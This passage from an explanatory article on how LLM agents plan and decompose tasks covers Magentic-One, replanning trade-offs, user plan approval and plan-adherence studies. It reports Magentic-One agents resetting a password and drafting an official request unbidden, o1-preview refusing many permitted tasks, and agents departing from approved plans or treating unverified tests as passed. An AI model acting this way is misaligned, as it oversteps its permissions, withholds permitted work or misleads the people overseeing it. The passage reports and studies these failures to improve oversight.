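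With a fixed plan, the run continues through steps 4 to 12 and gives an answer of 5,000 litres, a third of the true figure. An assistant that notices the word "district" can mention it, but no later step uses the remark. A missing page would have done less harm, because step 3 would have produced nothing and the run would have stopped.

If the planner revises the plan after each step, it reads the district's page before choosing step 4. It can then search again, open the town's own page and note the right number, which brings the run to 15 steps. If it misses the word "district" and carries on, it has another chance to catch the mistake at step 8, provided the water company's report mentions serving 40,000 people. This approach requires a planning call for every step, each with a longer history than the last.

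A planner that hands out subgoals might ask one worker for the population, a second for the volume lost and a third for the calculation. The first worker chooses steps 1 to 3 itself and can correct its own mistake if its instruction named the town. If it reports only "120,000", the planner has a plausible number but no page to check it against. If it reports "120,000, for Eastmere District", the planner can send the worker back while the second worker continues with the PDF.

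A planner might produce several candidate plans, one using the first search result, another the national census, and a third the number of residents in the water company's report. Comparing the plans before running them won't reveal the problem, because no agent has opened the district's page yet. Running all three gives 5,000, 15,000 and 15,000 litres. A majority vote then picks the right answer, but it would pick the wrong one if two of the plans led to the district's page.

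### Magentic-One's two loops

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that combines the second and third forms. Its planner, the Orchestrator, directs four specialists. WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer reads files, and Coder writes programs. ComputerTerminal runs those programs and contains no language model. The Orchestrator records its work in two structured notes, a task ledger for the whole attempt and a progress ledger for the current step.

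1. The Orchestrator reads the task and fills in the task ledger under four headings: facts that are given or verified, facts to look up, facts to derive by reasoning or code, and educated guesses.
2. It reads a description of each specialist and adds a plan to the ledger, as a list of steps in plain language with an agent assigned to each.
3. It fills in the progress ledger by answering five questions:
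   - Is the request fully satisfied?
   - Is the team looping or repeating itself?
   - Is it making forward progress?
   - Which agent should act next?
   - What instruction or question should that agent get?
4. If the request is satisfied, it goes to step 8.
5. If the team is looping or has stopped making progress, it adds one to a stall counter.
6. If the counter is at 2 or below, it sends the instruction to the chosen agent, receives the result and returns to step 3.
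7. If the counter is above 2, it considers what went wrong, what it has learned and what to do differently. It updates the task ledger and revises the plan. All the agents clear their contexts, and the Orchestrator returns to step 3.
8. It reviews the full transcript and the ledger, then gives a final answer or its best guess. It also comes here if the team reaches a limit on time or attempts.

Steps 3 to 6 are the inner loop. The outer loop creates the task ledger and returns to it each time the inner loop stalls. The plan may therefore stay the same for many steps, while the Orchestrator chooses a new instruction at each one. Fourney and colleagues describe the plan as a hint that no agent has to follow exactly.

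An instruction can be as small as a single click. WebSurfer turns each request into one browser action and reports the new state of the page with a screenshot and a description. Fourney and colleagues compare this to technical support over the telephone, where the expert knows what to do but can't touch the machine. WebSurfer can also answer a question about an entire document in one action, so the Orchestrator doesn't have to keep telling it to scroll down.

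In the Eastmere example, the stall counter would probably not help. After step 3 the request isn't satisfied, but the team isn't repeating itself and has just found a population, so the Orchestrator would probably report progress. The educated guesses could help more. If the Orchestrator had written down that Eastmere has about 40,000 people, it could compare that figure with 120,000. Fourney and colleagues included guesses so that the Orchestrator could use the model's memorized information without treating it as established.

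Reasonable repetition can also trigger the counter. *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Magentic-One team that was asked which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The team looked up the coordinates of one birthplace after another. The agents detected a long repetitive pattern, ended the task early and gave a wrong answer.

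Clearing the contexts removes the clutter of a failed attempt, but it makes the ledger very important. If the Orchestrator replans without noting in the ledger that the first page covered the whole district, WebSurfer no longer has a record of that page and may well open it again.

### What the planning contributes

To test the Orchestrator, Fourney and colleagues replaced it with a simpler one that only chose which agent would act next. Performance on GAIA's public questions fell by 31%. The simpler version had no ledgers, plan, progress tracking, loop detection or explicit instructions, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from losing the plan. Removing a specialist agent instead lowered performance by 21% to 39%.

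The most common problem in Magentic-One's logs was persisting with actions that weren't working, such as repeating a failed web search without changing the query. The second most common was marking a task complete without enough checking. GPT-4o found and labelled these problems, so the ranking is approximate. The Orchestrator's questions should catch both problems, but the model that directs the work also answers the questions, and its answers can be wrong.

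Newer models write reasonable plans fairly consistently. *C-World* (Xi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 50 long tasks that drew on a library of 5,571 tools. A planner first broke each task into a graph of subgoals. After each step by a second agent, the planner marked the current subgoal complete or pending, and it intervened when the second agent strayed or stalled. The same model played both roles.

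The models' scores for breaking down goals all fell between 7.7 and 8.7, while their scores for completing the task varied much more. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o mini scored almost the same on decomposition (7.72 and 7.71), but 4.70 and 1.13 on completeness. Xi and colleagues conclude that execution is the bottleneck. It's also possible that plans score well on decomposition if they look sensible, even when they differ in ways that matter later. For example, both Eastmere plans look sensible, but only one includes a check that the page covers the town.

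### The scores, then and now

Fourney and colleagues tested Magentic-One between August and October 2024. It answered 38% of GAIA's hidden test questions correctly and scored 27.7% on AssistantBench, which gives partial credit. Only 13.3% of its AssistantBench answers were exact matches. These runs used OpenAI's o1-preview for the Orchestrator's outer loop and the Coder, and GPT-4o for everything else. With GPT-4o alone, Magentic-One scored 32.3% on GAIA and 25.3% on AssistantBench.

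On WebArena, Magentic-One completed 32.8% of the tasks using only GPT-4o. The researchers left out o1-preview because it refused too many tasks, including 26% of those on WebArena's copy of GitLab, a site for managing code. Magentic-One completed 35.1% of the tasks that the team had used for debugging and 30.5% of the rest.

These results were competitive in 2024 but no longer are. A June 2026 entry on GAIA's leaderboard scored 93.36% on the test set, slightly above the 92% that people scored. GAIA's maintainers have closed the leaderboard for the public questions because it was "no longer informative". The benchmark can still identify poor systems, but top scores are now too high for it to distinguish well between good ones.

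WebArena scores have roughly doubled. In October 2026 Steel.dev listed 71.6% for a system in which Gemini 3 Pro acts as planner, reflector and summariser, and a separately trained model locates items on the screen. People score about 78%. The original benchmark was also flawed. *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 tasks, repaired faulty checks and clarified ambiguous instructions. *WebArena-Pro*, a newer benchmark with 300 tasks on 20 web applications, leaves more room for improvement. The best agent in its initial tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 37.0% of the tasks within 50 steps.

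Current performance on AssistantBench is less clear. The best score on Princeton University's *AssistantBench Leaderboard* is 38.8%, by OpenAI's o3, but that was on the 33 public tasks, while Magentic-One scored 27.7% on the 181 hidden ones. Princeton has also paused adding new models, so 38.8% probably understates what late-2026 systems can do.

The underlying models have also changed, so none of these gains can be credited to better decomposition alone. The comparisons that hold the model constant are more useful for choosing a form of planning.

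### Running several plans at once

Zhang and colleagues tested the fourth form by running three or five Magentic-One teams, all using GPT-4o, on the same GAIA question. A manager writes a plan for each team. If a team fails, the manager stores its plan and log, then writes the team a new plan based on the stored failures.

The system can stop when the first team answers, or it can wait for several answers and combine them. Let $t_{(1)}$ be the time at which the fastest of $n$ teams finishes, and $c_i(t)$ the amount that team $i$ has spent by time $t$. Stopping early then takes time $t_{(1)}$ and costs

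$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i(t_{(1)}).$$

Three teams cost less than three times as much as one because the slower teams never finish. In the tests, three teams were 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as one and cost 1.7 to 1.8 times as much, with about the same number of correct answers. Five teams were up to 2.2 times as fast and cost up to 2.6 times as much.

A model that read the answers and logs of three teams got about nine more of the 165 questions right than a single team did, at roughly three times the cost. With five teams, the gain was about eleven questions. Reading the logs often worked better than a majority vote and never did worse. In the Eastmere example, the model could learn from a log that one team had used a page about the district, which it could not tell from the figure of 5,000 litres alone. The model still sometimes rejected a correct answer that one of the teams had found.

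Asking for different plans didn't help. On GAIA's easiest questions, a manager that had to make each plan different from its earlier ones did slightly worse than one that ran the same prompt several times. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the manager added unnecessary steps to make its plans differ. The teams were also free to depart from their plans, so they took different routes even when the prompt was the same.

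### How often to replan

Most agents choose each tool call after reading the result of the last one. The usual argument for this is that tools and web pages are unpredictable, so a plan made in advance will soon be out of date. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) challenges this default. Many earlier comparisons, it points out, gave agents that planned ahead no way to recover from an error, which made planning ahead look more brittle than it needs to be.

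Their step-by-step agent works like ReAct's loop. A full-plan agent instead writes all its tool calls at once, $P = (a_1, \ldots, a_T) \sim \pi(q)$, where $q$ is the question and $\pi$ the model. The harness then executes the calls without consulting the model. If call $k$ fails, the model reads the calls made so far and their results $o_i$, and writes a new plan for the rest:

$$P' \sim \pi(q, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_k, o_k).$$

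When it replans, the full-plan agent has the same kind of information as the step-by-step agent. It just reads the results less often.

Otani and colleagues compared the methods on about 3,000 questions, using four models and three runs of each. Some of the questions required queries to a structured database. The others came from HotpotQA, and the researchers joined up to five of these together to make harder tasks. The prompts were nearly identical, with the same tools and worked examples. These are some of the results:

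| Questions | Model | Accuracy, full plan | Accuracy, step by step | Input tokens, full plan | Input tokens, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro (database) | GPT-4.1 mini | 80.4% | 80.6% | 43,719 | 119,431 |
| KQA Pro (database) | GPT-5 mini | 90.1% | 91.2% | 21,144 | 97,239 |
| GrailQA (database) | Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5% | 69.1% | 14,493 | 51,923 |
| HotpotQA (text) | GPT-4.1 mini | 57.2% | 60.4% | 22,017 | 31,737 |
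| HotpotQA (text) | Qwen3 235B | 51.7% | 61.5% | 23,911 | 33,917 |

Full plans and the step-by-step agent had similar accuracy in most of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Otani and colleagues report that full plans used two to three times fewer tokens, although the ratio for input tokens ranged from 1.3 to 4.7. The ratio was largest for KQA Pro, where the step-by-step agent had to reread 27 tool descriptions at every step. Full plans used more output tokens with every model except GPT-5 mini, but there were far fewer output tokens than input tokens. The saving in money may be smaller than the saving in tokens, since many providers charge less for input that repeats an earlier request.

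The researchers also measured how complicated each question was by drawing its required tool calls as a graph. The graph's depth $d$ is the length of the longest chain of dependent calls, and its breadth $b$ is the total number of calls divided by $d$. The Eastmere question has a depth of 9, because steps 4 to 12 must happen in order. Its breadth is $12/9$, or about 1.3, because the search for the population can run at the same time. Both methods did worse on deeper and broader questions, and planning step by step generally did not make the drop smaller.

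Gemini 3 Flash did much worse when it worked step by step than when it wrote full plans, partly because it often repeated the same call. On GrailQA, it repeated an identical call in 29.3% of questions when working step by step, compared with 1.9% with full plans. On HotpotQA, when the search tool returned only one document, the rates were 66.9% and 13.9%. In one run, the model searched for the occupations of the director John Schlesinger, got an error and sent the same search again. Otani and colleagues suspect that having to write the entire remaining plan pushes a model to reconsider its approach. These results are a good reason to test a model before assuming that frequent replanning makes it more adaptable.

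The results on HotpotQA are less favourable to full plans. Working step by step raised Qwen3's score by almost ten percentage points and GPT-4.1 mini's by three, both statistically significant gains. The two reasoning models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, showed no such gain. HotpotQA is the closest of these tests to web research, because the agent searches ordinary text without fixed database fields to rely on. For a weaker model on that kind of task, reading each result before choosing the next step still seems worth the tokens.

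A more basic reason not to apply the finding to every agent is that the full-plan agent replans only when a tool call fails, which for the databases meant that it returned no valid result. The page about Eastmere District would return a valid number, 120,000. A full-plan agent would use that number in the division, and nothing would prompt the model to look at the page again. When the researchers made the tools less forgiving, both methods lost similar amounts of accuracy, but that change mostly produced more empty results, which the agent can detect, and didn't test how well either method copes with a believable wrong answer.

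Full plans also work poorly when the agent has to explore before it knows the steps. A planner can't specify which link to click on a page that nobody has opened. Waiting for a tool to fail is also risky when actions have lasting effects, because an agent may send an email to the wrong person without triggering an error. Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined data tasks and say that step-by-step planning may remain better for exploratory or highly uncertain tasks.

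Chen and colleagues argue that the right amount of replanning depends mainly on how uncertain the environment is. A plan made at the start takes little compute and is easy to inspect if the environment stays as the planner expected. They treat the study by Otani and colleagues as a challenge to replanning by default, and note that nobody has yet cleanly tested whether uncertainty determines which method works better. Such a test would use the same model and tools while varying how often the environment changes. Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* covers a benchmark with some of the features this test would need, including changes during a task, unclear instructions and time limits.

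For now, a sensible design is to plan ahead and add checks for results that are valid but wrong. In the Eastmere plan, a single call after step 3 could check whether the page describes the town. That would take far less compute than replanning after each of the twelve steps, though someone has to foresee which results need checking.

### Letting a person approve the plan

The user can sometimes supply that foresight. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) adapted Magentic-One in *Magentic-UI* so that the user can edit the plan before any agent acts on it. They had reason to want more oversight, because during Magentic-One's development its agents had tried to reset an account's password after repeated failed logins and, in one case, had drafted a freedom of information request to a government body.

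In Magentic-UI, the Orchestrator first asks the user about anything unclear in the task. It then writes a plan in which each step has a title, details and the name of an agent. The user can edit the steps directly, ask for changes in a message or request a new plan. Execution starts only when the user presses "Accept Plan" or types "accept". In each round, the Orchestrator checks whether it needs to replan and whether the current step is complete. A new plan goes back to the user for approval.

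The plans are short enough to read. In tests on GAIA, AssistantBench and a set of tasks on live websites, the median plan had two steps and the longest had nine. Each step can cover many actions, so the twelve steps for Eastmere might become three: find the population, find the volume lost, and calculate. Someone who lives there could prevent the mistake by adding "the town, not the district" to the first step, but someone who doesn't know that the district exists would probably accept the plan as it is. Nobody can spot the wrong page in the plan, because the agent chooses the page later.

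A separate safeguard covers individual actions. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval and scrolling never does. For a possibly irreversible action, such as clicking a button, a language model judges whether approval is needed.

Mozannar and colleagues tested how much a helpful user improves Magentic-UI by having a language model play the user on 162 GAIA questions. Magentic-UI answered 30.3% correctly on its own with GPT-4o. It reached 42.6% when the simulated user ran on the stronger o4-mini, and 51.9% when the user ran on GPT-4o but had extra information about each question, including a plan written by a person who had solved it. Most users would have far less information. The simulated user also supplied the final answer whenever Magentic-UI gave none, which happened on 18% of questions when the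 user had the extra information. These results show that good help improves accuracy, but they don't isolate the effect of approving a plan.

Twelve people also tried Magentic-UI for an hour each. Many edited the plans before accepting them, usually to add personal preferences, and several found that the system then followed the plan faithfully. Others were disappointed when it didn't follow their changes. Three thought it was excessive to have to approve the revised plan after requesting a change.

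One participant noticed that Magentic-UI was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website, but decided to trust the answer anyway. Four other participants wanted to be able to correct a completed step and rerun the task from there. With that feature, a user who discovered the Eastmere mistake at the end could replace the population in step 3 and keep the water company's report.

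## Whether the plan that was declared is the plan that is carried out

Some people who tried Magentic-UI changed a plan, approved it, and then found that the system didn't follow their changes. Most systems don't prevent this, because the plan is text in the agent's history and the model can act against it at any step. Magentic-One allows for this by describing its plan as a hint.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measures three properties of a planned run. The first two are adapted from *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for scoring how well an agent's goal, plan and actions fit together.

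- Plan quality is how well the plan suits the goal and the environment.
- Plan adherence is how far the agent's actions complete the steps that the plan declared.
- Plan-order faithfulness is whether the agent carries out those steps in the declared order.

The plan can be wrong, the assistant can leave steps undone, or it can do them out of order, and any one of these failures can happen without the other two. If the planner of the twelve-step plan for Eastmere's water losses forgets the conversion from cubic metres to litres, the assistant can complete every step in order and still answer 15 litres instead of 15,000. If the plan is sound but the assistant runs out of time after step 9, it has kept the order but left the last three steps undone. If the assistant reads the water company's report before looking up the population, when the plan put the population first, it has completed a good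 plan in the wrong order, and its answer is still correct.

### Three ways to run the same task

Oota and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-26B, none of which is among the strongest models of late 2026. They used 134 tasks from ALFWorld, 1,341 from Mind2Web, 500 from SWE-bench Verified and 204 from WebArena. They repeated the runs with three random seeds, under three conditions:

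1. No plan. The model works in an ordinary ReAct loop.
2. Advisory plan. The model chooses a planning mode and writes a plan, which the harness adds to the prompt of the same ReAct loop.
3. Enforced plan. The model chooses a mode, and a fixed program passes the task to an executor built for that mode.

The four modes are the four forms of decomposition described earlier: "predefined" (a fixed plan), "sequential" (a plan revised after each step), "hierarchical" (subgoals for workers) and "search" (several candidate plans). In search, each candidate runs from a fresh start and a judge model picks the best result.

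### How the verifier matches steps to actions

A rule-based program, the verifier, checks the runs that had an advisory plan. It first removes any text from the plan that doesn't describe an action. It then tries to match each remaining step to an action the agent took, using benchmark-specific rules about the step's purpose and the object involved. The matches must keep the steps in their declared order, and the verifier looks for the best set of matches overall instead of taking the first match for each step. A run passes only if every step has a match, but the agent may take other actions in between.

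In one run, the plan was to go to the countertop, take a mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. The agent visited two countertops before it found the mug, then did the rest in order, so the verifier passed the run. The verifier doesn't check whether an action succeeded. A single missing step fails the whole run, so the score combines whether the agent followed the planned steps with whether it did them in order.

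This table shows the percentage of runs that passed, by the number of steps in the plan:

| Benchmark | Model | All plans | Under 4 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 27.4 | 53.3 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 23.7 | 66.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma 4 | 21.5 | 91.7 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.6 | 73.3 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
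| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6 | 36.1 | 62.4 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma 4 | 28.2 | 70.1 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4 | 33.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6 | 23.5 | 47.9 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| SWE-bench | Gemma 4 | 12.1 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 67.9 | 84.5 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 24.7 |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6 | 42.2 | 65.9 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 | 5.4 |
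| WebArena | Gemma 4 | 61.4 | 76.1 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 32.5 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for three of the benchmarks, but this leaves out Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench. Results are better on WebArena, which Oota and colleagues attribute to short plans, averaging 3.3 to 3.8 steps. Their table, however, gives averages of 5.1 to 6.7 steps, about as long as on the other benchmarks, so the reason is unclear. Some cells for very short and very long plans contain few runs.

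Longer plans fail more often in every row, but this could happen even if agents follow them just as carefully as shorter ones. If an agent has a 77% chance of carrying out each step, independently of the others, it completes a plan of $n$ steps with probability $0.77^n$, which is 31% for 4.5 steps, 18% for 6.5, 10% for 9 and 4% for 12. These figures are very close to Qwen3.6's results on Mind2Web for plans of four steps or more. The fall is steeper on ALFWorld, and the type of plan may partly explain this. Qwen3.6 kept to 30.5% of its sequential plans there, which averaged five steps, and 4.6% of its hierarchical plans, which averaged nine.

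### What enforcement adds

The next table gives the percentage of tasks solved. The "best single mode" column shows the result of enforcing one mode on every task, and the last column shows the result of enforcing whichever mode the model chose.

| Benchmark | Model | No plan | Advisory plan | Best single mode | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 91.8 (search) | 72.1 |
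| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 79.6 (search) | 66.7 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma 4 | 11.2 | 15.3 | 60.0 (hierarchical) | 56.0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 5.7 (search) | 5.1 |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 5.2 (search) | 3.4 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma 4 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 14.7 (predefined) | 11.3 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4 | 36.0 | 44.2 (hierarchical) | 41.5 |
| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6 | 17.9 | 22.3 | 33.0 (hierarchical) | 31.3 |
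| SWE-bench | Gemma 4 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 29.0 (hierarchical) | 25.7 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 45.5 | 47.2 | 58.0 (search) | 46.0 |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6 | 33.2 | 33.8 | 57.7 (search) | 40.4 |
| WebArena | Gemma 4 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 37.8 (hierarchical) | 43.2 |

An advisory plan made little difference, and all three models did slightly worse with one on Mind2Web. The main gains Oota and colleagues report come from DeepSeek-V4. Its score rose from 0.48 with an advisory plan to 0.92 with the best enforced mode on ALFWorld, and from 0.36 to 0.44 on SWE-bench Verified.

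I would not read the ALFWorld figure as the effect of enforcement alone.

 

The ALFWorld comparison changes several things at once. Search tried about three candidate plans per task and had a judge choose between the results, whereas the agent with the advisory plan had one attempt. To test the effect of extra attempts, Oota and colleagues ran the loop without a plan three times and used the same judge. DeepSeek-V4 then solved 52.6% of the ALFWorld tasks, so extra attempts explain little of the gain there. On SWE-bench, the same procedure reached 41.0%, which covers more than half of the gain from 36.0% to 44.2%.

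A closer comparison keeps the type of plan the same. Most of DeepSeek-V4's advisory plans on ALFWorld were sequential, and enforcing sequential plans on every task raised the success rate from 48% to 63.3%. A judge model gave both sets of plans the same average quality score, 2.84 out of 3. The gain in success rate is therefore a better estimate of what a matching executor adds, although some of it may come from this executor also revising the plan between steps.

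"Enforced" also has a narrow meaning here, because the program controls which instruction each worker receives and when, but not what the worker does with it. In three of the four modes, the ALFWorld and SWE-bench prompts label the worker's step or candidate plan a "HINT", to be ignored if the task needs something else. Oota and colleagues treat the enforced runs as faithful to the declared order by construction and don't run the verifier on them.

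Adherence to the plan was sometimes very low in these runs. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4's hierarchical plans averaged 13.7 steps, of which the workers completed 2.0. The hierarchical mode was still the model's most successful. Smaller instructions and more calls to the model are more likely explanations for that success, which can't have come from completing the plans.

### Bad choice or bad execution

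When a planned run fails, the model may have chosen an unsuitable mode, or the executor may have been unable to solve the task in any mode. To tell these apart, Oota and colleagues used forced dispatch, which ignores the model's choice and runs every mode on every task. Let $m_{i,p}$ be 1 if mode $p$ solves task $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. For $N$ tasks, the success rate of a single mode and the rate under a perfect choice for each task are

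$$S(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_{i,p}, \qquad S_{\text{perfect}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_p m_{i,p}.$$

Suppose there are four tasks, and search solves the first two while hierarchical planning solves the second and third. Each mode scores 50%, but a perfect choice between them would score 75%. If a model chooses search for the third task, it fails because of that choice, since hierarchical planning solved the task. The fourth task fails under either mode. The researchers can score any set of choices by looking up the results, without running the tasks again.

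A perfect choice of mode for each task beat the best single mode by 3 to 24 percentage points. Most of that advantage seems to be luck, because trying four modes gives each task four chances. Running the best single mode three times, and counting a task as solved if any run succeeded, came within three points of the perfect choice on every benchmark.

When the models chose the mode, they did worse than the best single mode in 11 of the 12 combinations in the table. They also matched modes to tasks no better than chance. When the researchers shuffled a model's choices among the tasks, its success rate hardly changed. Letting DeepSeek-V4 reason before choosing lowered its ALFWorld score from 72.1% to 65.6%. Adding eight worked examples raised it to 81.2%, still below the 91.8% from using search every time. For now, a developer would do better to test the modes and settle on one than to let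 the model decide.

### When leaving the plan makes sense

A failed check by the verifier is weak evidence that an agent did something wrong. A sequential plan is meant to change as results come in, but the verifier compares the actions with the original list. The check suits search plans even less. One such plan listed two routes for heating a tomato, one if it was in the fridge and one if it was on the countertop. An agent that finds the tomato on the countertop has no reason to complete the fridge route.

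People also disagree about what counts as keeping to a plan. Two annotators judged 100 ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71% of them. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.35. The verifier agreed with each annotator about as well, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34. Its verdict on any one run is therefore unreliable, though the large differences between short and long plans are harder to dismiss.

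Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, used a coarser measure that people agree on almost perfectly. They studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, whose standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. Their compliance score is

$$PC = (PPC \cdot POC \cdot PPF)^{1/3},$$

where $PPC$ is the share of the planned phases that appear in the run, $POC$ is the share that appear in the right relative order, and $PPF$ falls when the agent adds phases of its own. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has $PPC = 0.5$, $POC = 0.5$ and $PPF = 1$, for a score of 0.63.

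Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan significantly more closely on the bugs they fixed than on those they didn't. GPT-5 mini showed no such pattern. It often skipped the reproduction test when the bug report already contained enough information, and followed the plan more closely on harder bugs. This is sensible adaptation, but it lowers the model's compliance score.

Following the plan sometimes led to worse results. Without a plan, each of the four models fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it did not fix with one, although repeated runs showed that many of these differences were due to chance. In the cases that Liu and colleagues inspected, the agent with a plan wrote a faulty reproduction test and then kept changing its patch to pass that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and fixed the bug. The researchers warn that the model may have remembered the fix from its training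 data.

All four models still fixed more bugs overall with the standard plan than without one. DeepSeek-R1 complied least but fixed far fewer bugs without the plan, so a plan can help even an agent that doesn't follow it closely. An incomplete plan could be worse than none. Liu and colleagues conclude that strict compliance is "neither necessary nor always beneficial".

A plan can change what an agent does first. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave agents customer-service tasks in which they could usefully look up either of two records first. On the retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna began with record A in 90.9% of runs when the plan put A first, and in 0.3% when the plan put record B first. With no plan, it began with A in 84.9% of runs, so comparing only the A-first and no-plan runs would show a difference of six points and could suggest that the plan had almost no influence. In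 full retail and airline tasks, though, the plans produced no clear change in success.

That experiment measured one early choice with the plan in view, but a plan's influence may weaken later. *Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) compared a model's internal state just before each action with and without the plan in its history. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. In a smaller test with Qwen3, the difference grew over time, so the pattern isn't general. It is also hard to tell how much the model has stopped using the plan, because removing the plan shortens the history and the agent's later thoughts can repeat parts of it. Reminders seem to help. When Liu and colleagues repeated the plan every five steps, all four models fixed more bugs.

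### What a person approves

Approving an agent's plan does not amount to approving its actions. The agent may depart from the plan, and even if it follows the plan, it has to fill in details that the plan doesn't contain. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone approving a high-level plan can't catch an error in the inputs to a particular tool call. For example, "Email the report to the client" may be a good step, but the agent can still send the report to the wrong address.

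Developers sometimes review less code because they assume the agent followed its plan, according to earlier interviews cited in *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026). Of the ten practitioners interviewed for *Waypoint* itself, six skimmed plans, limited their time on them or passed straight through the plan review, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line, which is a much safer way to divide the effort.

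The tool Waypoint shows a plan's assumptions and lets developers attach comments and acceptance criteria to parts of the plan. Sixteen developers who compared it with the plan modes in Claude Code and Codex reported more control and spent longer reviewing, which should improve the plan. Developers can also check the finished work against the acceptance criteria, but the criteria don't hold the agent to the plan while it works.

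Users often complain that agents depart from approved plans. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, 11.5% of the reports involved an agent straying from the expected course, such as a plan agreed with the user. This is a share of complaints, so it doesn't show how often agents stray.

*Soteria* (2026) describes a system that enforces a plan by checking each tool call against the plan's current state before running it. In one example, a model handling a cancellation tries to skip a required check. The system blocks the call and lists the actions allowed at that point, and the model corrects itself. This is much stricter than handing out steps in order, and it suits procedures where skipping a step is never acceptable. But the same kind of rule, applied to SWE-agent's standard plan, would have forced GPT-5 mini to write reproduction tests it didn't need.

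When the agent needs room to adapt, it can report its departures from the plan instead. Under the procedure in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), the agent asks about consequential ambiguities before it acts on a plan, and reviews any material adjustments before it reports back. The user then learns that the plan changed, if the agent recognises the change as material. Reporting comes too late for an action that nobody can undo. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action during a long run, and recommends deciding which actions need approval by their risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Under that rule, the agent would need approval for the email itself, with the address filled in, even if the user had already approved the plan to send it.

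## Failures between the planner and the assistant

The assistant receives even a good, user-approved plan only as a series of messages, and the planner learns what happened only from the replies. Suppose the planner working on Eastmere's water losses writes, "Find the population of Eastmere." The assistant searches the web, opens the page about Eastmere District and replies, "120,000." The run can fail because of either message or because of how either agent handles the message it receives.

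### An instruction and its reply

A planner's instruction can be ambiguous, for example because it doesn't specify the town or the year. *SwarmBench* (2026), in its scoring guide for orchestrators, lists vague assignments such as "check this" among the common failures of delegation. An assistant could ask what the planner means, but often it doesn't. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a run in which the agents had to give five stars to every song in a user's Spotify playlists. The Spotify agent requested an access token, the supervisor agent looked for one among the account passwords, and the agents ended up using a password as the token.

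The reply can also leave out something the planner needs, such as the word "District" on the page. In another run from the same study, a supervisor agent held the user's personal details and directed agents that each operated one app. The phone agent had instructions that the username must follow a particular format, but it didn't pass this on, and the supervisor didn't ask why the login had failed. The logins kept failing, and the task failed as a result. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of search systems with an orchestrator and an executor, similarly found that the orchestrator doesn't learn that a retrieval failed unless the executor reports it.

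Sometimes the planner rejects a correct reply. In one of the search runs, the assistant correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. In its reasoning, the planner dated the novel to 2022 and concluded that the assistant was wrong, even though the planner's instructions described the assistant as a specialist in factual questions.

Planners also accept replies they should question. HyperAgent, a system for fixing bugs, has a planner that directs several specialists. In one run, its executor said that the test output it had supplied was only an example. The planner thanked it for running the test and treated the test as passed.

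Finally, the agents have to stop at the right time. In one mathematics run, the assistant correctly answered that the problem lacked the necessary information, but its partner kept telling it to continue. In another, the agents found the correct answer, that a man had spent $4,500 at a market, but then calculated how much money he had left and submitted $5,500. In ChatDev, the simulated software company, the chief product officer instead ended discussions before the agents had dealt with all the requirements.

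### Fourteen failure modes

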